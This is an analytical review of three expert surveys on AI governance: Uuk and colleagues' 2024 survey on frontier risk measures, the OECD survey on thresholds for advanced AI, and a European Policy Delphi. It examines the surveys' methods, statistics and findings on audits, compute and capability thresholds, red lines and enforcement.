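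Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, tested whether forced choices of this kind predict what people do. They asked Americans about ten policy issues, randomly assigning them to different question formats. Some rated their support on an ordinary scale. Others had 100 credits to buy votes for or against the policies, and each extra vote on the same policy cost more than the last. All of them were then given chances to act on their views, for example by donating to a campaign group or writing to a senator. The votes were better than the ordinary ratings at predicting who would act, although the ratings also did reasonably well. The researchers argue that ordinary ratings let respondents express strong support for one policy without giving up any support for another.

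Choosing ten measures is cruder than buying votes because every chosen measure counts the same. It also shares a weakness that Cavaillé and colleagues describe. If the limit is too tight, respondents may drop some items more or less at random. The 2024 questionnaire was long, and Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that some differences between the ratings and the lists might be inconsistencies, not real preferences.

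The two methods nevertheless gave broadly similar results. Across the 27 measures, the correlation between a measure's average agreement and the share of top-ten lists that included it is about 0.8. *The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) likewise found that ratings and rankings put a sample's overall preferences in a similar order. Incident reporting, pre-deployment risk assessment and third-party audits had the three highest average ratings, and all three were among the four measures that appeared on the most top-ten lists.

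Whistleblower protections were the other measure in the top four. They ranked seventh in average agreement but second, behind incident reporting, in the share of respondents who strongly agreed. The ratings therefore already contained some information about priorities that agreement rates don't show.

#### Measures that changed places

Prohibiting high-stakes applications ranked 24th of the 27 measures in average agreement but sixth in the top-ten lists. Uuk and colleagues suggest that experts thought it would work better alongside other measures. Respondents may also have chosen their top ten mainly with the risk they considered most serious in mind, whereas the average gives all four risks equal weight, so bias counts as much as CBRN risks. Capability restrictions and advanced information security also ranked higher in the lists than in average agreement, and both had low ratings for bias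 and much higher ones for CBRN risks and critical sectors.

Advanced model access for vetted researchers moved the other way, from fourth to 14th, plausibly because it overlapped with other measures. The list included four ways for outsiders to examine a model or a company's tests: audits, external assessment of testing procedures, and two forms of researcher access. Someone who had already chosen audits might reasonably have used the remaining places for something else. A measure can therefore rank low in the top-ten lists because it adds little to the others, even if it would work well alone.

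How the team grouped the measures also affects the result. "Risk-focused governance structures" combined board risk committees, chief risk officers, ethics boards, internal audit teams and a requirement for several people to authorise important decisions. Respondents could select all of these with one of their ten choices, and the combined item came fifth. If each structure had been a separate item, as several were in 2023, they would have competed with one another.

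The lists also cannot show how the 27 measures compare with those the team left out. Krosnick (1999) pointed out in *Survey Research* that people tend to choose among the options offered even when the best answer is missing. There were many other options. In 2025, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* collected 831 mitigations from just 13 documents, although many entries in a collection that large are bound to overlap.

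#### The eight recommended measures

Uuk and colleagues used both the ratings and the lists to recommend eight priority measures, the first nine in the table apart from prohibiting high-stakes applications. All eight appeared in more than 40% of top-ten lists and had over 50% agreement for every risk. Staged deployment and shifting investment from capabilities to safety also met both conditions but were not recommended. Each was in 31 lists, one fewer than input and output filtering, the least chosen of the eight. The lower end of the priority list therefore depends on a single respondent's choice, while third-party audits, in 49 lists, rank well above it.

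### Differences between fields

AI safety experts were by far the largest group, so their answers count most in the overall figures. Their lists differed noticeably from those of the other 47 respondents.

| Measure | AI safety experts who chose it (of 29) | Other experts who chose it (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | 22 | 27 |
| Incident reports and information sharing | 20 | 22 |
| Staged deployment | 17 | 14 |
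| Whistleblower protections | 15 | 26 |
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 15 | 25 |
| Access for vetted researchers | 6 | 21 |
| Data curation | 5 | 20 |
| Risk assessment before development | 2 | 24 |

At least half of each group of experts chose audits, whistleblower protections and pre-deployment risk assessment. The groups differed most over assessing risks before development begins. Only two AI safety experts chose this measure, but it was the fourth most popular among the other experts. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for comparisons across all 27 measures. Some respondents wrote that it is hard to predict a model's capabilities or the harm it might cause before it is trained. AI safety experts may have been especially aware of this difficulty.

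Experts outside AI safety also disagreed with one another. Seven of the 12 CBRN experts and 16 of the 29 AI safety experts chose intolerable-risk thresholds, but only one of the 13 experts on democratic processes did. Only three of those 13 experts chose incident reporting, which Uuk and colleagues describe as highly regarded across all expert groups. Seven of the eight infrastructure experts chose advanced information security, compared with two of the 14 experts on bias.

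Groups of 8 to 14 people are too small to support firm conclusions, but the pattern makes sense. A threshold suits a danger that arrives suddenly when a model gains a particular ability, but it is harder to say when a model's influence on elections becomes intolerable. A single ranking of measures for "systemic risk" therefore partly reflects how many specialists of each kind took part.

### The experts' written reservations

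Unlike in the 2023 questionnaire, respondents could explain their answers, and they wrote about 120 pages of comments. The team read these with help from Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic language model, to find initial patterns and shorten summaries. People reviewed the results, but the team warns that errors could remain.

Even the most popular measures drew reservations. Some experts said that audits lack standard evaluation methods and depend on auditors being competent and independent. Several doubted companies' own risk assessments, since a company that wants to release its model has an interest in finding it safe. Many approvingly likened incident reporting to the systems used in aviation, and several wanted it to include near misses, but one feared that there could be too many reports to manage.

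Some experts doubted whether certain technical measures work at all. They wrote that the knowledge in a model is interconnected, so it is difficult to remove everything related to a broad problem such as bias, and that users might be able to recover what developers had removed. Others thought that filtering training data would take a lot of labour and could make models less capable.

Uuk and colleagues conclude that experts considered internal measures, such as governance structures and investment in safety, less effective unless they included independent oversight. The experts' comments may support this conclusion, but the numbers support it only weakly. Depending on the risk, between 59% and 79% of respondents agreed that governance structures would be effective, and almost half put them in their top ten measures.

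### The assumption of ideal enforcement

Respondents were asked to assume that each measure was legally required and well executed, and that a competent regulator would supervise the companies. There is a good case for this instruction, because a legislator deciding whether to make audits compulsory needs to know whether compulsory audits would help. Without a common assumption, one expert might have rated a rigorous audit and another a superficial one, and readers could not have told whether the experts disagreed about the value of audits or the competence of regulators.

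The drawback is that the instruction assumes away several of the hardest problems. If a measure is "legally required", respondents don't have to consider whether a company would accept it when its competitors had not adopted it. "Well executed" assumes away the shortage of reliable tests and qualified auditors, and "competent regulator" excludes the possibility that a company could mislead or ignore the authorities. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have overestimated the practical effect of some measures, and several participants complained about the significant "ifs" involved.

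The assumption may also have changed the ranking of the measures, because poor implementation would weaken some more than others. Suppose that measures achieve nothing when done badly. If a good audit would halve a risk but only 30% of audits would be good, audits would reduce the risk by 15% on average. If filtering a model's inputs and outputs would reduce the risk by only 25% when done well, but companies would do it well 80% of the time, the average reduction would be 20%. Audits would then rank above filtering under the survey's assumption, even though filtering would reduce the risk more in practice. These numbers are invented, but experts' doubts about auditors suggest that the problem is real.

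Some respondents may not have followed the instruction to assume competent regulators and compliant companies. Whistleblower protections should matter less under those conditions, since they are most useful when a company is hiding something from its regulator, but they were the third most popular choice. When invited to suggest further measures, several experts proposed strict fines for non-compliance and making vendors liable for damages, which are ways to secure the enforcement they had been asked to assume. Any such lapses make the ratings more realistic but harder to interpret, because nobody knows which respondents were imagining ideal conditions.

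Even if enforcement were perfect, the ratings would not show how much a measure would reduce a risk, because respondents said only how far they agreed that it would do so effectively. Someone could be certain that incident reporting would prevent a few accidents but still believe that most of the danger would remain. Respondents also did not weigh costs, and the team cautions against treating a high agreement rate as a recommendation to adopt the measure.

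In the later Delphi study of AI risks, Saeri and colleagues used a less generous assumption. They asked experts how severe each risk would be if organisations and governments made "pragmatic, cost-effective" efforts to address it. This is closer to ordinary conditions, but the question covers those efforts as a whole, so the answers cannot show which measures contribute most.

The 2024 assumption appears to have been far from practice, judging by companies' own safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on whether they had defined and tested their safety measures precisely and planned to monitor them over time. The median score was 21%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 41%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have reached 54%. All 12 scored zero on committing not to interfere with external evaluators'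 findings, although the audits that most of the experts put in their top ten depend on that independence.

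## The OECD survey on thresholds for advanced AI

In the 2024 survey, a majority of experts thought intolerable-risk thresholds would be effective against each of the four risks. Uuk and colleagues did not ask them what such thresholds should measure or how many there should be. These questions were already pressing because, at a May 2024 summit in Seoul, 27 countries and 16 AI companies had committed to setting thresholds, according to the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*.

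*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how a panel of experts responded to 98 statements about thresholds. AI staff at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, ran the survey with outside researchers. Jonas Schuett also led the 2023 survey.

### Four kinds of threshold

Respondents read that a threshold is a predefined point above which additional mitigations are necessary. The definitions then separated thresholds by what they measure.

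A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025).

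A capability threshold depends on what the model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one from Anthropic: the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use CBRN weapons. A model that reached this threshold would need stronger safeguards. Schuett, Choi and colleagues define a capability threshold to include both the worrying ability and the mitigations adequate for it.

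A red line is a capability that is unacceptable no matter what mitigations are in place. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists meeting in Beijing proposed several. One was that an AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and take part.

A risk threshold directly limits the probability and severity of harm. In the standard example, from aviation, the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) outlines a possible AI version, in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points, with X and Y left unspecified.

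Not everyone uses the terms this way. OpenAI's safety policy uses "risk thresholds" where other documents use "capability thresholds", and the OECD's own announcement of the project used "risk thresholds" for every kind of threshold, including compute thresholds. Some respondents may have answered using their own definitions.

### How the survey worked

Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, the team invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts, which draws on government, business, academia and civil society, and 111 AI researchers from outside it. The team extended the deadline three times, and 166 of the 379 people invited (43.8%) took part. About a quarter of those who gave their sector worked in the public sector, and slightly fewer in the private sector. In the 2023 survey, by contrast, half the respondents worked for frontier developers.

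All the questions were optional, and many people stopped early. About 160 people responded to the statements on the first topic, the qualities that thresholds should have, but only about 113 responded to those on the last. The paper's flow chart shows 116 people who finished and 55 who did not, which adds up to 171 rather than 166, a discrepancy too small to affect the results.

Respondents used the same five-point scale as in 2023, and the paper discusses the answers mainly as means from −2 to 2. None of the 98 statements addressed whether thresholds are a suitable way to govern AI, and Schuett, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have implied that they are. Some members of an OECD expert group raised the same issue when they discussed the preliminary results in November 2024. According to a summary by the OECD (2025), they thought a threshold might suit a risk that rises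 substantially once a certain value is exceeded, as with speed limits for cars, but not every other risk.

The team also held a public consultation from 26 July to 1 October 2024 to catch views that the survey's fixed statements had missed. It consisted of six open-ended questions on the OECD's website, and 45 people took part. They included Lennart Heim, who had co-written a paper on the uses of compute thresholds, and Sara Hooker, who had written one on their limitations. At least four participants had also answered the survey. Because the participants were not a cross-section of the public, the consultation is more useful for understanding the experts' reasons than as a separate measure of public opinion.

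### What respondents agreed on and what they rejected

Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has exceeded a threshold (M = 1.56). The statement with the second-most support was that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54), which is a good reason for outside verification. Respondents also agreed that companies may downplay risks, intentionally or not, to stay within a limit (1.44).

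Respondents wanted companies to scrutinise a system further before deployment if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49). They also thought thresholds should be enforceable by government authorities (1.46) and "future-proof" (1.47), which the questionnaire defined as updated periodically.

Verification by accredited third parties had a mean of 1.28, compared with 0.89 for state bodies and 0.79 for companies assessing themselves. The mean fell to 0.46 when the statement referred to "unaccredited or accredited" auditors. Support for outside checks evidently depended on assurance that the auditors were competent. Experts who commented on audits for Uuk and colleagues raised the same concern.

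Respondents to the OECD survey clearly rejected several statements, most strongly on who should set thresholds, whereas every practice in the 2023 survey had a positive mean.

| Who should set thresholds | M |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

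Frontier developers were writing their own thresholds at the time of the survey, and still were in 2026. This was close to the arrangement that respondents liked least. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that the companies' thresholds differed substantially and often depended on internal tests that outsiders could not check.

Respondents agreed more about who should not decide alone than about who should decide. The popular option was a panel that includes every interested party, but this leaves open who decides when its members disagree. Under the statement on governments and companies, governments would set outer limits and companies would set the individual thresholds within them. Opinion on that statement was almost evenly divided.

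Respondents also rejected a single compute threshold (−0.53) and a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67). They supported having a threshold above which risk is unacceptable (1.25), but they also wanted different limits for different types of harm, such as deaths and economic damage (1.22), which a single threshold could not provide.

### Compute, pausing and open models

Schuett, Choi and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation, the typical distance of answers from the mean. If half a group somewhat agreed with a statement and half somewhat disagreed, the standard deviation would be 1. If half strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed, it would be 2. The highest figure for any statement was 0.97, so respondents were divided on some points but not polarised.

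That figure was for the statement that some thresholds should be defined by training compute. The statement's mean was only 0.28, compared with 1.13 for capability thresholds, 1.07 for risk thresholds and 1.01 for red lines.

The case for compute is mainly practical. Erben and colleagues point out that developers can estimate it before building a model, and that outsiders may be able to check it without seeing proprietary information. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, though Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this link has weakened, partly because developers now also improve models by letting them reason longer before answering.

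Comments in the consultation were similar. Nineteen participants valued compute as an early indicator of what a model might be able to do, 25 called it an imperfect proxy for risk, and 14 thought that compute thresholds would quickly become outdated. But 26 wanted compute thresholds to complement other kinds of threshold, while only three considered them sufficient alone and only four strongly opposed them. Survey respondents likewise agreed that compute should not be the sole test of unacceptable risk (1.20). The remaining dispute is over whether compute should serve as a first filter to pick out the systems that need a closer look (0.68).

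Respondents were nearly as divided over pausing. The statement that capability thresholds should determine whether a company pauses development had a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.96, and about a fifth of respondents were neutral. Support was greater when the statement specified the circumstances. The mean for pausing development and deployment was 0.83 when a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company cannot put adequate mitigations in place, and 1.27 when a model crosses a red line. Many respondents seem to have regarded a pause as a last resort for when safeguards fail or cannot help.

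The third dispute was over whether to set separate thresholds for open models, whose weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) anyone can download. The standard deviation was 0.95. Anterola and colleagues explain that users can copy an open model, retrain it and remove its safety features, so the same capability may lead to more harm. However, a good risk threshold would already account for how a company releases its model, so a separate one might be unnecessary. A stricter limit would also fall hardest on companies whose business depends on open release.

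### Private-sector respondents

Some of the disagreement ran between the private sector and everyone else. Schuett, Choi and colleagues report five statements with a clear gap.

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | −0.167 | 0.788 |
| Open models should have separate thresholds | −0.417 | 0.515 |
| Companies should notify an independent public body if a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.5 | 1.333 |
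| The limits of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 0.667 | 1.455 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | −0.083 | 0.697 |

Both groups agreed with the notification proposal, though to different degrees. Their mean responses on using compute to trigger scrutiny fell on opposite sides of neutral, although the private-sector mean was close to it. Self-interest is an obvious explanation for the gap, since both proposals would give authorities a reason to look at a company's model. A more charitable explanation is that people who work with the technology may know better how easily a developer could stay below a compute limit, or how many harmless models would exceed it.

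The 2023 survey found no significant difference between sectors on any single practice, so these gaps deserve a closer look. With 98 statements, chance alone would produce about five for which a 95% confidence interval excluded zero. But if the published intervals are of that usual kind, each of the five gaps is more than three times its standard error, and chance would be expected to produce fewer than one gap of that size. At least some of the differences are therefore probably real. (For the first statement, the lower end of the interval appears as −0.148, which must be a misprint for −1.48.)

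The size of the gaps is much less certain. All five private-sector means are multiples of 1/12 and the other five are multiples of 1/33, which suggests that the comparison covered only 12 people from the private sector and 33 from elsewhere, though about 25 private-sector respondents had finished the survey. In a group of 12, one person moving from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would raise the mean by a third of a point.

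"Private sector" is also a much wider category than "frontier developer". The respondents who agreed to be named included employees of Google and Microsoft, but also of IBM, the accountancy firm PwC and several small companies. Readers therefore cannot tell from the figures whether the firms that would have to obey the thresholds were more sceptical than the firms that merely use AI.

### Why agreement fell as the statements became specific

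Respondents largely agreed on the qualities of a good threshold. They agreed less, or not at all, on specific statements about how to set thresholds, how many to have, or what should happen when a model exceeds one.

| General statement | M | More specific statements | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds should be justified | 1.42 | Base risk thresholds on expert opinion | 0.63 |
| | | Base them on thresholds in other industries | 0.61 |
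| | | Base them on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| | | Base them on the risks people accept in daily life | −0.02 |
| There should be a threshold for unacceptable risk | 1.25 | Have more than two tiers of risk thresholds | 0.50 |
| | | Have two tiers | 0.02 |
| Capability thresholds should show when a model needs more mitigations | 1.21 | Use them to decide whether to deploy a system | 0.79 |
| | | Use them to decide whether to shut one down | 0.71 |
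| | | Use them to decide whether to pause development | 0.50 |

This is partly because the general statements did not compete with one another. A respondent could want thresholds to be verifiable, enforceable and justified, and had little reason to oppose any of these. The specific statements were often alternatives. Someone who wants three tiers of risk thresholds will disagree with having two, so the mean ratings for rival options cannot all be high.

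The five statements that drew the most "I don't know" answers were all about the number of thresholds. The published shares of these answers range from 8.7% to 13.7%, but they match counts out of 161, the largest number of people who answered any statement. No more than 120 people answered any of these five, so the true shares were probably between 12% and 19%.

Respondents sometimes agreed even on very specific proposals. For example, they rejected leaving thresholds to companies alone almost as firmly as they endorsed anything. They also strongly supported pausing when a model crosses a red line, but this follows almost directly from the definition, because a red line is a capability that no mitigation can make acceptable. The 2023 statement on pausing was similar because it referred to "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. In both cases, the hard part is deciding which capabilities qualify.

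Not all the general qualities were popular either. The statement that thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers had a mean of only 0.62, and nearly a third of respondents were neutral. Yet respondents also wanted external verification, and a number is much easier to check than a description. They also gave the least support to compute, which is probably the easiest of the four metrics to verify. They preferred risk thresholds, even though they agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23).

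Interviews from a year later suggest why. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, most of them from frontier developers and universities, about AI systems that can do AI research. The interviewees were split on whether red lines for such systems were a good idea. The paper describes a "specification problem". In one interviewee's words, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" captures the worry, but nobody knows exactly how to measure self-improvement. A score on a programming test is easy to measure, but a model could pass without being dangerous, or be dangerous without passing. Two experts with the same fear could therefore disagree about every concrete version of the rule.

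The survey does not show how far experts disagree about the level of any threshold, because none of its statements included a specific level. Respondents instead rated methods for setting one. The use of threat models, which describe how harm could come about, had a mean rating of 1.05, and no other method had a mean above 0.63. Setting an actual level would probably be harder. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), companies' thresholds remain largely qualitative. A phrase such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons identifies the right concern but is too imprecise to enforce consistently.

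Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common levels from expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm done by each success. For example, if there are 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected harm is $20 million a year. An AI model that raised the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3% would increase the expected harm by $25 million, to $45 million.

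Few real values are available for these quantities. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues had to use their own illustrative assumptions for most of them. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too limited to support any number.

Better data would not settle whether an extra $25 million of expected harm is too much. At the November 2024 meeting, some of the OECD group's experts said that researchers can measure the level of risk, at least in principle, but that how much risk a society should tolerate is a value judgement. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a later discussion (not the paper of the same title by Koessler and colleagues), adds that a precise probability can conceal such judgements.

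The EU's compute threshold shows that a dispute over the level can persist even when everyone accepts the principle. The AI Act already provides for updating the figure of 10²⁵, as the survey's respondents would want. France and Germany pushed to raise it to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). By April 2026, tens of models were expected to exceed it within months, but the Commission had not committed to a change (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

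Disclosure, which leaves the decision about what to do next to someone else, was less contentious than most other consequences. Almost all the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed favoured some form of transparency, and several of those who doubted red lines preferred mandatory reporting. Respondents to the OECD survey were also much more willing to have a company notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (1.16) than to have the threshold determine whether development pauses (0.50).

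## A Policy Delphi on European AI governance

Ojanen and colleagues asked 29 European AI experts both what they wanted and what they expected. The 2023, 2024 and OECD surveys did not ask whether experts expected governments to act on their views. Ojanen and colleagues surveyed the experts in mid-2024, as the EU was completing the AI Act, and published the results in December 2025. They used a Policy Delphi, a method for finding disagreement rather than settling it. The questions covered public policy on AI in general, so only some concern frontier developers.

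### The panel and the two rounds

The team tested its questions at an expert roundtable in Brussels in October 2023. In April 2024 it emailed the first questionnaire to 203 people with a record in digital or AI policy, such as European Commission officials and people who had written relevant articles, and 22 answered. It sent the second questionnaire to the same list in May and June. This time 19 people answered, including 12 of the original 22 and seven who were new.

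Fourteen percent of those invited answered at least once. Of the 29 respondents, ten worked for NGOs or think tanks, nine were academics, seven were EU policymakers and three came from industry.

In the first round, panellists rated how probable and how desirable eight possible developments were, using a five-point scale for each rating. They also chose or ranked risks and priorities. In the second questionnaire, they rated how important more specific policy options were or how far they agreed with them. The team dropped the ranking questions because panellists had found them difficult. Both questionnaires had space for panellists to explain their answers.

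Panellists did not see the detailed results of the first round. The second questionnaire referred only to general findings, and nobody rated the same statement twice. Ojanen and colleagues explain that the first round had produced a great deal of text, that the second had a different purpose, and that newcomers had no earlier answers to revise. These are sensible reasons, but without the exchange and revision that distinguish a Delphi study from an ordinary questionnaire, the study was in practice two linked surveys.

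### What the panel wanted and what it expected

The table gives the mean ratings for the eight developments. The scales run from 1 (very undesirable or very unlikely) to 5 (very desirable or very likely), with 3 as neutral.

| Development | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 |
| New ways for citizens to take part in EU AI governance | 4.14 | 2.82 |
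| Public infrastructure and open-source systems at the core of the EU's approach | 3.95 | 3.09 |
| A powerful European AI Office within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| Severe restrictions on larger AI models for safety reasons | 3.33 | 2.68 |
| EU regulation hinders innovation and drives companies abroad | 1.86 | 2.64 |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up | 1.67 | 4.18 |

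Ojanen and colleagues call this pattern a "desirability-probability gap". Among the developments the panel favoured, the gap was widest for global governance, which 18 of 21 panellists considered desirable but only 6 of 22 considered likely. Citizen participation had the second-widest gap.

The gap is probably real. Participants in forecasting surveys tend to rate the developments they want as more likely (Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues, 2021, *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys*), and that bias would make a gap of this kind look smaller than it is.

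Ojanen and colleagues go further and conclude that the experts saw the most desirable policies as the most improbable, but the ratings don't support this. Of the six developments the panel favoured, severe restrictions on larger models were rated both the least probable and the least desirable. The probability ratings for global governance and citizen participation were only just below neutral, which suggests doubt more than a firm expectation of failure. Panellists also judged whether these developments would happen rather than whether they could, and a government may decline to set up a citizens' panel that it could easily organise.

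The panel was much surer that regulators would fall behind. Eighteen of 22 thought it likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, and nobody thought this desirable. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*, Brandt and Segal report a similar result from a larger survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. They write that foreign policy experts agreed on almost nothing except that no one is prepared to govern the AI that could be coming.

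In their comments, the European panellists drew different conclusions from the speed of AI development. One wanted governments to find faster ways of making decisions. Another rejected the premise, arguing that laws express a society's values and that new technologies have to adapt to them.

### The main tensions

In the second round, panellists rated how important different measures would be for keeping the AI Act useful as the technology changes. Giving enforcement authorities enough resources scored highest (mean 4.44 out of 5), with 15 of 18 panellists rating it as important. Updating the law's details through secondary legislation came second (3.94). Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, came last (3.39), although the EU increasingly relies on them.

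Panellists were more divided over whether the law should define AI in technology-neutral terms, without tying the definition to particular techniques. Six considered this very important, but four considered it unimportant. The mean importance rating was 3.61, the same as for the Act's risk-based approach, on which panellists agreed much more closely.

Ojanen and colleagues conclude that regulation lasts if politicians remain committed to enforcing it, and that clever drafting matters less. This is plausible, and several panellists pointed to weak enforcement of the EU's data protection law as a warning. But the question did not cover where the money for enforcement would come from or what authorities should give up to pay for it. Some invitees worked in the Commission department that houses the AI Office, so they may have had an interest in its budget.

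The panel firmly rejected continued EU reliance on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice (1.95). Ojanen and colleagues class this as a high level of consensus, which they define as more than 80%. The published percentages fit 16 of 20 people disagreeing, which is exactly 80%, while the published mean and standard deviation fit 15 of 19, or 79%. Both fall just short of the threshold, though the panel's rejection is clear either way.

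The same panel gave international cooperation on standards the highest rating of five forums for global governance (3.63). The two answers are compatible if panellists objected to industry being in charge and not to standards themselves. This is hard to tell because one statement covered both self-regulation and three separate tools. Murray Turoff, who introduced the Policy Delphi, advises researchers to split such compound statements (chapter in Linstone and Turoff, *The Delphi Method*, 1975).

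Panellists disagreed about computing power, as respondents did in the OECD survey. They rated AI infrastructure and computing power as the most important stage for future EU regulation (4.05), but only 11 of 19 agreed that the EU should proactively regulate infrastructure, computing power and chips. Ojanen and colleagues note that such rules could quickly become obsolete if developers learned to build models with less computing power.

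On industrial policy, the panel strongly favoured public computing infrastructure (4.42) and stricter competition rules for dominant companies (4.32), but was lukewarm about growing large European AI companies (2.79). Its main worry was the concentration of power, which 12 of 22 panellists put among the three most prominent risks to democratic societies. One panellist doubted that a European competitor would serve citizens any better, since it would face the same competitive pressures as the American companies.

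### Risk mitigation and transparency

Ojanen and colleagues did not ask separately about audits, incident reporting or dangerous capability evaluations. In the closest question, 21 panellists ranked five aspects of AI governance, with 1 as the most important.

| Aspect of governance | Mean rank | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, fairness and trustworthiness of AI systems | 2.81 | 1.75 | 4 |
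| Safety of advanced models, through evaluations and restrictions | 3.00 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Access to computing power and use of data | 3.00 | 1.34 | 2 |
| Concentration of power | 3.05 | 1.47 | 2 |
| Citizen participation | 3.14 | 1.49 | 3 |

Transparency, fairness and trustworthiness was the aspect that divided the experts most, although Ojanen and colleagues describe it as the foremost of several priorities on which the panel agreed. Its interquartile range of 4 on a five-place ranking means that at least a quarter of the panel put it first and at least a quarter put it last. Some of the last places may have been mistakes, since panellists had trouble with the ranking questions and misread a similar one so often that the team discarded its results.

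The order of the five aspects also means very little. If all 21 people had ranked them at random, the average ranks would have differed by at least this much about 97% of the time. Panelists were more consistent about the safety of advanced models, which at least half of them ranked third.

Answers to the other questions on safety and transparency also suggest that these were middling concerns. Five of 22 panellists chose the safety and security of advanced systems as one of the three most prominent risks to democratic societies, and four chose opaque systems. Five counted too little emphasis on the safety of advanced models among the three main gaps in the EU's approach. In the second round, most disagreed that international cooperation should focus primarily on the risks of frontier AI (2.68). Several explained that they worried more about harm to society in the near and medium term than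 about existential risk.

Severe restrictions on larger models divided the panel too. Ten of 21 considered them desirable, five undesirable and six were neutral. Only three of 22 thought them likely. Ojanen and colleagues report high consensus that such restrictions are unlikely, because 82% answered either "neutral" or "unlikely". They measure consensus by adding up the two most popular neighbouring answers, so the nine neutral panellists are counted as agreeing with those who answered "unlikely".

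These results are compatible with the near-unanimous support for dangerous capability evaluations in the 2023 survey. A person can want developers to test their models and still think breaking up concentrations of power is more urgent. The 2023 respondents never had to weigh safety practices against other aims of AI policy.

### The case for seeking disagreement

Ojanen and colleagues argue that a Policy Delphi suits AI governance better than a Delphi that aims for consensus. AI is changing quickly, its effects are uncertain and scientists do not agree about them, so there is no correct answer for a panel to converge on.

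Turoff's original argument was similar. He wrote that a policy question has no experts, "only informed advocates and referees". A decision-maker therefore needs to hear the strongest opposing arguments and does not need a panel to decide.

This is a good argument, but the European study does not test it, because no second panel tried to reach consensus on the same questions for comparison. Ojanen and colleagues also found more agreement, or at least neutrality, than they had expected, and their main conclusion about enforcement was one the panel agreed on.

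The design may have contributed to this. Turoff wanted panellists to state their positions, explain them, assess one another's reasons and then reconsider. He observed that people with strong views at first assume their opponents have misunderstood the problem, and begin to take the other side's arguments seriously only in the third round. The European panel stopped after two rounds and never assessed those arguments. Turoff also left out the neutral option to force people to take a position. The European survey included one, and "neutral" was the most common answer, or tied for most common, on the probability of at least four of the eight developments.

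A survey that measured only agreement would have found strong support for global governance and citizen participation but missed the gap between hopes and expectations. Readers might then have concluded that such policies had good prospects. The ratings that revealed the gap all came from the first round, and any one-round survey could ask about probability as well as desirability and invite comments, as Uuk and colleagues did. The second round helped mainly by letting the team follow up broad concerns with questions about specific policies, including the question on enforcement.

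### The limits of a small European panel

With 19 people in the second round, one person's answer changes a result by about five percentage points. Even if the 18 who answered the question on enforcement had been a random sample, the true level of support could have been anywhere from about 59% to 96%. They were not a random sample, and most of the people invited did not reply.

The results also cannot show whether different kinds of experts disagreed. Beiderbeck and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 people in each group being compared, but no group here had more than eight in either round. Only one person from industry took part in the round in which the panel rejected self-regulation. Ojanen and colleagues accept that the panel's make-up may have increased support for formal regulation, and mention an earlier Delphi study on AI ethics in which regulation was among the least popular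 measures. They think the finding on enforcement is more reliable because companies also want legal certainty, which may be true, but three people from industry are too few to confirm it.

A small panel can still be useful for generating policy ideas. *Framework for Democratic AI Governance* (Ojanen, Björk and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy roadmap to 2035 based on the Delphi results and three workshops. The first stage, from 2026 to 2028, includes building enforcement capacity, and the target date for giving citizens an established role is 2032.

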